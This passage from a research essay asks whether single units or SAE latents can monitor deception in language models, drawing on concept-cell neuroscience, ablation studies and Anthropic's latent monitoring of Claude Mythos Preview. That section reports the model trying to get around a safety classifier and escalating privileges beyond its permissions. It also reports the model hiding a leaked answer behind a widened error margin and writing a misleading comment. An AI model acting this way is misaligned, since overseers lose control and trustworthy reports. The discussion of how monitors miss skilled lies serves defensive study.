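Refitting a probe for every new model version, as Duan's results might suggest, risks making the probe worse. Jayabahu tested one model, with its weights unchanged, under 14 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the lies under every prompt, while probes refitted for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000. Under the prompt with the widest gap, both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with the ally. A developer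 who refits a probe after an update and checks it only on honest answers could therefore replace a working monitor with a broken one without noticing.

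## Representing deception versus deceiving

Suppose a latent responds to deception and nothing else, in every wording and language and after every update. When it fires, an overseer can be confident that the model is processing something to do with deception. A model has to process deception to summarise a fraud trial or turn down a request for a phishing email, as well as to deceive someone. The fourth premise goes further, holding that the model is deceiving someone whenever the latent fires.

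Concept cells give some idea of how often this inference might fail. Researchers have recorded them firing in many situations where the person they respond to was neither present nor pictured.

### Firing without the person

A neuron can respond to a picture that a person only imagines. Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Imagery neurons in the human brain*, recorded single neurons in patients who looked at two pictures, then closed their eyes and imagined whichever one the experimenters specified. Of nearly 300 neurons, 14 changed their firing in the same way when patients imagined a picture as when they saw it, according to Science News' *Brain sets sights on mind’s eye*. Some of the 14 were in a visual area and others in deeper structures linked to memory and emotion.

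A larger study, *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* by Wadia and colleagues (2026), examined a region that helps people recognise objects. Neurons there are less selective than concept cells. About 80% of those that responded to pictures used a distributed code, in which a neuron's firing depends on how far an object lies along one dimension of variation. Patients saw hundreds of images of faces, animals, plants, words and small objects, then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects. Wadia and colleagues found that 43 of 107 neurons that used this code became active again during imagery. Wadia told Michigan Public, in *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), that the neurons reactivated with "roughly equal strength".

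An observer with recordings from only one of those 43 neurons would therefore struggle to tell a seen object from an imagined one. The researchers could easily tell the two apart using the whole set of recordings. The other 64 neurons probably helped, since they had responded to pictures but did not become active again during imagery.

Even a pronoun can activate a concept cell. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues analysed 307 hippocampal units from 49 sessions. Dolan's *Concept cells and pronouns* (2024) reports that 22 patients took part. The researchers first found cells that responded to a particular person or character, such as Shrek. The patients then read pairs of sentences, such as one in which Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant, followed by one in which he ordered a drink. The Shrek cell fired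 at "Shrek" and again at "he".

The cell did not respond to "she", or to "he" when the first sentence left Shrek out, according to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds*. It was therefore responding to what the pronoun meant. A deception latent with the same property could detect a model agreeing to "do it" when "it" meant falsifying a report, but the latent could also fire when the model wrote that it would never do it.

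Concept cells also fire during sleep. In the story experiment described in the previous section, Niediek and colleagues recorded the cells through the night after the patients had learned their stories. The 29 concept cells in the hippocampus averaged 2.28 spikes per second while the patients were awake and 1.97 in slow-wave sleep, a difference that could be due to chance. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the rate fell to 1.81. A spike in a concept cell therefore does not show that the person it represents is in the room.

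During slow-wave sleep, cells for concepts from the same story tended to fire together, particularly during ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. During ripples, the spike counts of 13 pairs of concept cells had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.04 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The order in which the cells fired did not detectably match the order of the story. In the hippocampus, only 11 of the 28 pairs with a clear firing order followed the story's order.

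It is less certain that learning the story caused the cells to fire together in sleep. Pairs of selective neurons that fired together more during recall also did so more in slow-wave sleep, with a correlation of 0.20 across 110 pairs. The correlation between recall and the period before the patients had seen the story was similar, at 0.22. Niediek and colleagues treat only the sleep correlation as significant, but they had about half as many pairs for the earlier period, so some pairs may already have tended to fire together.

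A cell may also fire for something associated with its concept, as the Aniston neuron did for Lisa Kudrow. Such links can form quickly. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which neurons began to respond to a second, unrelated concept after the patient learned to pair it with the first. In about half of these cases, the neuron responded as fast to the second concept as to the first.

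A concept cell can also fail in the opposite way, staying silent while the person's picture is on the screen. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* (Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers flashed a picture and then masked it with another image, so that patients recognised it on some trials and missed it on others. Concept cells fired only when the patient recognised the picture, even though the picture and its duration were the same. When each eye was shown a different image, the cells' firing matched the image the patient perceived.

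A deception latent's activation might similarly depend on whether the model represents its behavior as deception. If training has taught a model to treat an overly flattering progress report as ordinary good service, the report could mislead its reader without activating the latent. Whether that counts as deception or an honest failure depends on the definition, but the developer would want to know about it either way.

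### The item and the question about it

If a concept cell fires whenever its concept is in use, other neurons must reflect what the person is doing with the concept. Florian Mormann's group at the University of Bonn has studied this with a picture-comparison task. Each trial begins with a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". The patient then sees two pictures, one after the other, and chooses the one that better answers it.

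Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations between concepts*, used this task with 12 patients and recorded 2,512 neurons. They counted 61 as concept neurons because each responded to only one of the session's four pictures and responded more strongly to questions that named what that picture showed. Thirty-three of the 61 also fired for other pictures, but only when the patient had to compare those pictures with the neuron's concept.

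One neuron, for example, responded to a picture of a tie. When the tie came first and a strawberry second, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was on the screen. Across the population, these second responses began about 400 milliseconds later than direct ones. They disappeared when the patients saw pictures presented the same way but only had to count red crosses. They were also close to zero when the patients were asked which picture was brighter, a question they could answer without thinking of a tie.

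The tie neuron's second response therefore indicated that the patient was using the concept, although the screen showed something else. It also revealed something about the task, but only to someone who knew which pictures the patient had seen. An observer could have concluded that the patient was looking at a tie from the spikes alone.

In a follow-up study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) investigated where the question itself was represented. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients in 49 sessions. In each session, they combined five questions with four pictures that had already made neurons respond, over 300 trials. They then tested whether each neuron's firing while a picture was on the screen depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two. At their significance threshold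 of 0.001, about three neurons would show each effect by chance.

| What the neuron's firing depended on | Neurons |
|---|---|
| The picture only | 511 |
| The question only | 119 |
| The picture and the question, each separately | 55 |
| A particular combination of picture and question, with or without other effects | 50 |
| None of these | 2,374 |

A typical neuron in the first row responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. One in the second row fired during every picture, but only in trials that began with "Older?". One in the third row responded to a hamburger, and more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life. One in the fourth row fired for a train only when the question was which image was brighter.

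In all, 597 neurons varied with the picture and 200 with the question, but only 73 varied with both. The overlap was larger in the hippocampus, where 21% of the neurons that varied with the picture also varied with the question. Rey and colleagues had found that only one of 33 cells responded differently to two stories about the same person. The results are compatible, because a story is mostly background, whereas a question changes what the patient must do with the picture.

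Bausch and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on neurons pooled from all the sessions. Using neurons that varied with the picture, a classifier identified the picture 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Using neurons that varied with the question, a classifier identified the question 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they trained the question classifier on some pictures and tested it on others, it was still right 76% of the time. These neurons therefore responded to the question in much the same way whichever picture it was about.

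Within a single session, accuracy was only 23% to 30%, depending on the question. Sessions had about four question-dependent neurons on average, so a classifier had few informative inputs. The high pooled figures show that this part of the brain contains the information, but they don't show that anyone could have read it reliably from one patient on one day.

In six sessions, the researchers recorded both picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and question neurons in the hippocampus. The question neurons tended to fire about 40 milliseconds after a picture neuron fired. This pattern was absent before the experiment, appeared during it and lasted afterward. It was statistically clear in only three of the six sessions, from two of the four patients. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain links an item to its context mainly by activating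 separate neurons together, and much less by giving each combination its own neuron.

Someone who recorded only the 511 neurons in the first row would know that the patient was thinking about a biscuit, but would learn little about whether the patient was judging its size or its price. Those neurons may carry some information about the question, since many effects too weak to pass a strict threshold might add up, but most of the information was in other neurons.

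Judging biscuits is very different from lying, and a transformer need not have separate units for content and for what is done with it, as the hippocampus does. If one did, its deception latent would respond to deception as the biscuit neuron responds to biscuits, and an overseer would need other units to tell whether the model was describing a deception, rejecting it or carrying it out.

### Five cases for a deception latent

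An overseer who wants to know when a model is deceiving people has to distinguish at least five cases, all of which could activate a latent for deception.

| What the model is doing | Example | What an ideal monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about a lie | Summarising the evidence in a fraud trial | Stay silent |
| Writing a liar in fiction | Drafting a con artist's dialogue for a novelist | Stay silent, unless someone will take the text as true |
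| Refusing to lie | Explaining why it will not write fake reviews | Stay silent |
| Suspecting the user of lying | Doubting that a user owns the account they want to unlock | Stay silent, and leave the user to a separate monitor for misuse |
| Lying | Telling a user that tests passed when they failed | Fire |

Fiction is a difficult case because the words alone may not be enough to tell whether someone is being deceived. A fake letter from a bank could be part of a thriller or an actual scam, depending on what the user does with it. In the scam, the model may be helping to deceive a third person without deceiving the user, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the monitor should cover such cases.

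A latent that fires when a model refuses to lie and explains why would raise an alarm over behaviour the developer wants. If the developer then trained the model to suppress the latent, the training could discourage such explanations as well as lies. The same latent could also fire when the model suspects the user of deception, so the monitor has to distinguish who is deceiving whom.

The cost of confusing these cases depends on how common the harmless ones are. Let $p$ be the share of answers in which the model lies, and $m$ the share in which deception comes up in one of the four other ways. If a latent detects the concept perfectly, it fires on all of these answers and no others, so

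$$P(\text{lying} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{p}{p+m}$$

In the earlier example, 100 of a million answers were deceptive. If deception comes up harmlessly in another 1% of answers, the latent fires on 10,100 answers, and only about one alarm in 100 is real. The latent correctly detects the concept each time, so a larger dictionary or a better label would not help.

A standard test could easily miss this. On the full million answers, the latent's AUROC would be 0.995, because it does not activate on nearly all the harmless ones. If researchers compared the lies only with harmless answers that involve deception, the AUROC would be 0.5. The choice of harmless examples determines whether the test measures how well the latent detects the topic of deception or the act of deceiving.

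### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic met this problem when it monitored SAE latents during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview. It had not done this on such a scale before. The SAE covered a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the monitoring had several steps:

1. Anthropic listed the concepts it wanted to monitor, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
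2. An automated system built contrastive pairs for these concepts, meaning matched examples with and without the concept, and used them to find the corresponding latents. The researchers added other latents that had stood out when they studied individual transcripts.
3. At intervals, they sampled transcripts from training and noted each latent's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
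4. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups in which a latent was active for an uninteresting reason. Their examples are a model that was only reading about the concept and one that was writing fiction in which a character invokes it.
5. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones themselves.

The fourth step removes the first two cases in the table. The fifth would presumably remove refusals and suspicions about users, since neither is worrying behaviour by the model. Both steps sort cases by what happened in the transcript. The latents narrow down what to read, and a reader then has to work out whether the model did anything wrong.

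The threshold in the third step fits this purpose because it ranks transcripts and doesn't estimate the probability of misbehaviour. Each latent flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, even if all of them are harmless. With 50 independent latents, about 40% of harmless transcripts would get at least one flag, though related latents tend to fire together, which would lower the figure. Long transcripts also give a latent more chances to reach a high peak. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flags, false-positive rate or recall, so its examples show that the procedure can find interesting transcripts, but not how many it misses.

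In one of these examples, the model searched the computer's files for information about how its work would be scored and found the grading criteria. A latent labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search. A developer would want to see this transcript, but the label fits it only loosely, because looking for grading criteria does not in itself manipulate anyone.

The labels fit better in another episode. During a task in a web browser, the model concluded that its tools could not complete the task. It then opened the computer's application finder and used it to run system commands directly. Latents for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as the model planned and did this.

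A third transcript is harder to interpret. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug in the training set-up left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering this workaround, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worries that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it represents doing so as morally wrong, and that this behaviour could generalize to other situations.

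That worry is reasonable only if the latent reflected the model's view of its own action. It might instead have responded to the general idea of doing something improper, much as the tie neuron fired for a picture of a strawberry. Nobody had told the model not to change the files, and the missing tool was an accident, so this was probably a false alarm if the latent is meant to detect actual wrongdoing. The latent may still have been correct as a detector of what the model regards as wrongdoing, but there is no independent record of the model's view to check this against.

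#### Circumvention without a sense of wrongdoing

In one of several other sessions that Anthropic examined more closely, the model tried to write a script with a setting that would switch off permission checks. It was blocked by a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions. A "policy violation" latent was active both when the model first tried to include the setting and when it acknowledged that the classifier was right to block it.

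The model then planned to get around the block by leaving the setting out of the script but including a place where the user could add it at launch, with a comment explaining how. As it wrote the comment, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text mentioned none of these. The classifier blocked this version too, and the model wrote a clean script.

To find out how the model represented the workaround, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. It described the plan as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked that the model was circumventing a check, but not a belief that this was wrong.

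The conclusion about belief depends on the verbalizer, which can invent details. Anthropic treats repeated mention of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it, but this does not show whether the model endorsed the idea that its plan was legitimate. The fourth premise raises the same problem for a different instrument. The latents' effect on behaviour is also hard to interpret, because amplifying a latent for a forbidden act can make the model refuse, as the next section describes.

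#### The accident and the cover-up

The best evidence that latents can track an act comes from a session in which Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active.

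The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it had obtained it. It also widened the margin of error so that its answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so. These latents distinguished the mistake from the concealment that followed, whereas a latent that responded only to the topic of forbidden records might have fired from the moment the model received the instruction.

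In this case, the model had written down its intention, so anyone reading its reasoning could have seen it. Another session better shows what latents might add. The model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic concedes that this explanation is technically plausible, but latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as the model wrote and ran the code, which gave a reader grounds to doubt the comment.

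Both sessions came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version. Anthropic also chose these sessions because they were striking. They show that the latents can be active at the right time, but estimating how often this happens would require many ordinary sessions, including innocent ones in which a model deletes temporary files or declines to mention something.

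#### Mention and belief in tests

Awareness of being tested raises a similar difficulty, because a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one. Anthropic studied this in automated audits, in which another model puts Mythos Preview through invented scenarios. Some scenarios mention testing or monitoring outright, so Anthropic had a language model remove those transcripts before looking for signs of awareness. In the remaining transcripts, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed such signs, mostly in the verbalizer's descriptions rather than in Mythos Preview's own writing. In ordinary coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed them.

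The large difference suggests that the signs were related to the artificial scenarios. It does not prove that the model believed it was in a test, because the scenarios were also more dramatic than routine coding. Anthropic notes that false signs might be more common in real high-stakes work. It also built a separate read-out from pairs of prompts in which only one described the situation as a test, but this read-out was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

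### What context and human review can settle

A defender of latent monitoring can reply that overseers have the transcript to help them interpret a latent, and it usually makes it obvious whether the model is summarising a trial or talking to a customer. Similarly, neuroscientists conclude that a cell is responding to an imagined picture because they know the patient's eyes are closed.

This reply is largely right. Suppose reviewers, whether people or models, check the 10,100 alarms from the perfect concept detector, correctly dismissing 99% of the 10,000 harmless ones and recognising 70 of the 100 lies. That leaves 170 cases, of which 70, or 41%, are real lies, compared with about 1% of the original alarms. The latent reduces a million answers to about 10,000 for review, which then leaves few enough for a team to investigate.

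But the 30 lies that the reviewers dismiss also matter. If the latent catches a share $R_u$ of the lies and the reviewers recognise a share $R_r$ of those, the whole procedure catches

$$R = R_u \times R_r$$

A perfect latent followed by this review catches 70% of lies, and a latent that catches 90% would lower the total to 63%. Reviewers probably miss skilled lies more often than clumsy ones, because they mostly dismiss an alarm when the transcript contains an innocent explanation, and a skilled deceiver would leave one there. Review therefore works worst on lies that are hard to detect from the transcript, which are the ones where an overseer most needs a signal from inside the model.

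The filter for fiction has the same weakness. If reviewers discard anything that looks like a story, a model or a user could present a real plan as one. Reviewers could keep such cases for closer reading, but doing so would bring back some of the false alarms the filter was meant to remove. When the reviewer is a model from the same family, as in Anthropic's procedure, it may also miss the same things as the monitored model.

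Review also takes time. Anthropic applied its procedure to samples of training transcripts, where no one needed an answer within seconds. A monitor that has to stop an agent before it deletes a database has to act before anyone could group transcripts and read the worst of them. It could pause the agent at every alarm, but with 100 alarms for each real case, it would mostly interrupt harmless work.

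The latent can still add information when a reviewer has the transcript. In the pronoun study, some sentences introduced two characters of the same sex, so "he" could refer to either. The patients had to say whom they had pictured. Dolan reports that the Shrek cell had responded more strongly to the name "Shrek" on trials where the patient later chose Shrek. The cell's activity gave information about the patient's interpretation that the sentence did not contain. Similarly, an active concealment latent could reasonably make a reviewer less willing to accept an innocent explanation, provided researchers had measured how often the latent is active when the explanation is true.

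Overseers could also look inside the model for the context, using a design like that of Bausch and colleagues. Researchers could take specific deceptions, such as a false test result or a hidden trading loss, and have a model encounter each one in all five cases. They could then check which units vary with the topic, which vary with what the model is doing, and which respond only when it is lying. Training a classifier on some deceptions and testing it on others would show whether the signs of lying carry over to new topics, as the signs of the question carried over to new pictures.

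If language models resemble the patients in this respect, units that respond only to a particular combination will be rare, and a monitor will have to combine several units or use a probe. For the fifth case, the experiment also needs lies that the model tells without being told to, because lying on an experimenter's instruction may look different inside the model.

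## Ablation, steering and whether the model uses the unit

The evidence so far has mostly been about when a unit fires. Recordings alone cannot establish the fifth premise, that a model cannot deceive without the unit, so researchers have to intervene. In *ablation*, they remove or suppress a unit's activity and see what the network can no longer do. In *steering*, they raise or lower the activity and see how the behaviour changes. A unit is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and *sufficient* if activating it alone produces the behaviour.

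### Barometers

If a latent fires on many lies and on almost nothing else, an overseer can use it as an alarm even if the model doesn't use it. Similarly, breaking a barometer or moving its needle by hand has no effect on the weather, but the barometer is still useful because the pressure falls before a storm arrives.

An all-clear is more demanding, because the unit's silence has to rule out the act. Necessity would guarantee this. Let $u(x)$ be the unit's activity on input $x$, $B(x)$ what the model does, and $B_0(x)$ what it does when researchers hold the unit at zero. If the unit was at zero anyway, holding it there changes nothing:

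$$u(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(x) = B_0(x)$$

If the model never deceives on any input when the unit is held at zero, then it never deceives when the unit is inactive during normal operation. The reverse does not hold, because a unit that the model does not use could still have been active during every lie so far. Treating that unit's inactivity as a sign that the model is not deceiving would work for as long as the pattern lasted.

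The equation also shows a limit of ablation, which has no effect on the lies the unit misses because the unit is already inactive on them. For the lies on which the unit fires, ablation shows whether the model could have told them without it. Suppose a unit fires on 90 of 100 lies, and the model still tells 30 of those 90 when researchers ablate the unit. The unit's recall is 90%, but the model can tell 40 of the 100 lies without it, these 30 plus the 10 the unit missed. If later training led the model to tell all 40 without the unit, recall could fall to 60%.

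### Recognition without a hippocampus

Concept cells in and around the hippocampus fire when a patient recognises someone. If recognition depended on these cells, people who lose this part of the brain should stop recognising their friends.

The best-known case is H.M., whose surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides to treat his epilepsy, before anyone knew how important that region was for memory. Arruda and Quian Quiroga recount that he could no longer form new memories and lost some recent ones. But he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later attributed to damage outside the medial temporal lobe.

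Another patient, K.C., lost almost all of his hippocampus on both sides in a motorcycle accident in 1981. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, report that he could no longer relive events from his past but kept most of the facts he had learned about himself and the world. They add that many people with amnesia still know a great deal about family and friends from before their injury, although they may fail to learn who a new person is even after hundreds of meetings.

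K.C.'s injuries also reached the amygdala, the thalamus and other areas, so the abilities he kept are more informative than those he lost. He did very badly on a standard test of face recognition, for example, but any of the damaged areas could be responsible. The knowledge he still had, however, cannot have depended on the destroyed tissue.

Other evidence makes this less certain. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual tests may be too coarse to reveal a loss. Many come from research on more severe language disorders and ask patients to do things like name a picture of an apple. *Remote Memory in Epilepsy* (2022) reviews studies in which people with temporal-lobe epilepsy named famous faces less well than healthy people, both before and after surgery. But naming a face takes more than recognising it, and the disease and the surgery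 can both affect the neighbouring cortex. *Network-wide abnormalities explain memory variability in hippocampal amnesia* (2019) found that hippocampal damage had spared only one form of new memory, the recognition of faces. This bears only indirectly on concept cells, because the patients had just seen the faces for the first time.

A concept cell's firing probably reflects recognition rather than causing it. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues caution that the cells' link to recognition does not mean that their brain region takes part in conscious visual perception. They think the firing more likely helps the patient later remember seeing Jennifer Aniston's picture in the hospital. A cell could therefore be necessary for remembering the occasion even if the patient can recognise her without it, so anyone who claims that a cell is necessary has to say for which behaviour.

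Lesions also destroy too many cells to test the neurons that respond to a single person. The Bonn group, whose work on separate neurons for content and context appears in the previous section, has not yet tested the causal role of those neurons either. The University of Bonn's *A mystery of episodic memory solved* (2026) says an important next step is to find out whether deliberately disrupting the interaction between the two groups of neurons stops a person from retrieving the right memory or making the right decision.

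### Silencing neurons in monkeys

Researchers can inject a drug into a monkey's brain that silences a small area, such as the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), for a few hours. When a monkey reports a decision by looking left or right, some LIP neurons fire more as evidence for one side accumulates, so an observer can often predict the choice from their activity.

In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues separately silenced two brain areas, LIP and MT, while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. LIP's firing was more closely related to the monkeys' choices than MT's, but silencing LIP did not measurably change their decisions. Silencing MT, a visual area whose neurons respond to the motion itself, badly impaired them.

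*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) notes that in some other experiments, silencing LIP on one side of the brain did bias the monkey's choices towards that side. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (2022) may explain why results differ. In that study, silencing the area impaired decisions, but the monkeys compensated on two time scales, so an experiment could find a deficit or none depending on when the researchers tested the monkeys.

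LIP also contains neurons that respond to particular numbers of objects. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) found no evidence that judging number depends specifically on this region. It suggests that the number neurons may belong to a general system for whatever categories matter in the current task.

A neuron's activity can predict a choice because it contributes to the choice, or because a decision made elsewhere feeds back to it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes one way to tell these apart. Researchers measure how well slow electrical signals in a visual area predict a monkey's choice, silence the area's neurons, and measure again. Feedback from a decision may still work as a safety alarm, provided it arrives before the act.

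### The dispute over selective units in image networks

In an artificial network, researchers can silence any unit exactly and leave everything else alone. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three networks that classify images: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer one for small photographs, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger collection. They compared each unit's average activity for its preferred class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its average for all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

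$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6, and one that is active only for dogs scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with the damage (0.095). In the network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They also trained networks on images with scrambled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns did. They concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

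Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show the damage from removing a unit. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from AlexNet, an older image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and for more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

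An overseer who tests whether a model needs a deception latent should therefore measure deception rather than general performance. Zhou and colleagues' results also show that the network usually had other ways to recognise a class. Without its bed unit, for example, it could still recognise many bedrooms. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

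Two of the original researchers answered in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018). They accepted that a unit's selectivity is related to how much ablating it harms the worst-hit class, but reported a correlation of only about 0.22, which means selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in damage. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. By then the two groups largely agreed on the facts. Selectivity alone is a poor guide to whether a unit matters to the network, even for the unit's own class, so researchers have to test each one.

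Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, saw two problems with removing units one at a time. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the job is unimportant. And the network learned its task with the unit in place, so the damage does not show whether it could have learned the task without such units. They therefore changed the training itself:

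$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. In another, Leavitt and Morcos cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. The selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to combinations of them. Encouraging more selectivity than the networks learned in ordinary training lowered accuracy in every case.

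A network can thus learn to classify images with hardly any selective units. Selectivity may still be useful in a network that has it. In their broader review from the same year, Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments in which researchers removed many units at once and found selectivity mildly beneficial. The worry for monitoring is that if training works against a selective unit, even accidentally, the network may lose the unit but keep the ability. However, this evidence comes from image classifiers and does not establish that a large language model could lose its selective units with as little harm to its performance.

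### One neuron for Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons in language models that control the recall of facts about one person or thing. They chose 200 well-known people, places, films and other subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and did most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

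To find a candidate for Donald Trump, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each neuron's activity as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below its average on 399 general prompts, and then calculated a stability score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

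A neuron whose readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24, because it is less consistent. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell.

This score measures how consistently a neuron responds across prompts. It does not include the neuron's response to any other entity, so a neuron that fired equally for every American politician could get the top score. The researchers also used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can easily look consistent by chance. They acknowledge that this may make individual results unstable.

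For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies an entity early. The score may contribute to this pattern, because early layers have had less opportunity to combine the name with the preceding words, so their activity should vary less between prompts.

#### Suppression

Most of the evidence for selectivity comes from the next step, in which Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activity by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model recalled facts about the cell's own entity and about others. With the Obama cell at −3, recall about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppression substantially reduced recall about the cell's own entity without destabilising the model.

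Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence of necessity, but multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 does more than remove it. A neuron with activity $a$ adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is the direction it writes. Setting the neuron to zero removes $a\,w$. Multiplying it by −3 replaces $a\,w$ with $-3a\,w$, a change four times as large, which also reverses the neuron's contribution. The model might still have recalled Obama if the neuron had only been set to zero, so the number of strictly necessary neurons could be well below 131.

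#### Injection

To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the model's internal state at X to an average over many entities, then activated one cell there. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

The model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly when the real name was in place. Activating the right neuron recovered the answer on 63.3% of those 109, compared with 1.8% for either the average state alone or another entity's neuron. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using more neurons raised that number only to 42.

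The researchers tried nine injection strengths for each entity and reported the best, which they acknowledge could inflate the result. This is unlikely to explain most of it, because if each strength had an independent 1.8% chance of success, nine attempts would succeed about 15% of the time, far below 63.3%. A more important limitation is that the average state already encodes that X is some entity. The cell is enough to select which one, and the rest of the network can then retrieve the facts. Scoring only the first token may also count a loose association, such as between Obama and "Michelle", as a success.

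#### Aliases and shared last words

Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. After instruction tuning, the top cell was unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test.

The full list of cells gives some reason for caution, because several pairs of different entities share a cell: Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The researchers recorded activity at the last token of each name, so these cells may be responding to the shared final word. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and "FBI" shares no word with its full form. Still, recall about Trump is a weak control for a cell's selectivity. A stronger test of the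 Madrid cell would suppress it and ask the model about both the city and the club.

The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. In the comparison below, Yona and colleagues injected up to five cells for each entity.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities among these that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
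| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four other models, different forms of a name led to the same top cell only 30% to 50% of the time. In OLMo, which had the best injection results of the four, suppressing a cell also reduced recall about the control entity. A newer Qwen model had similar early-layer cells, but the evidence that they mattered was weaker.

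Yona and colleagues have good evidence that a single neuron can strongly influence what one model recalls about one subject, but this is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Even in the best case, 69 of the 200 candidates failed the suppression test, and Yona and colleagues say that these neurons need not be the model's only way to reach a fact.

### Turning down deception

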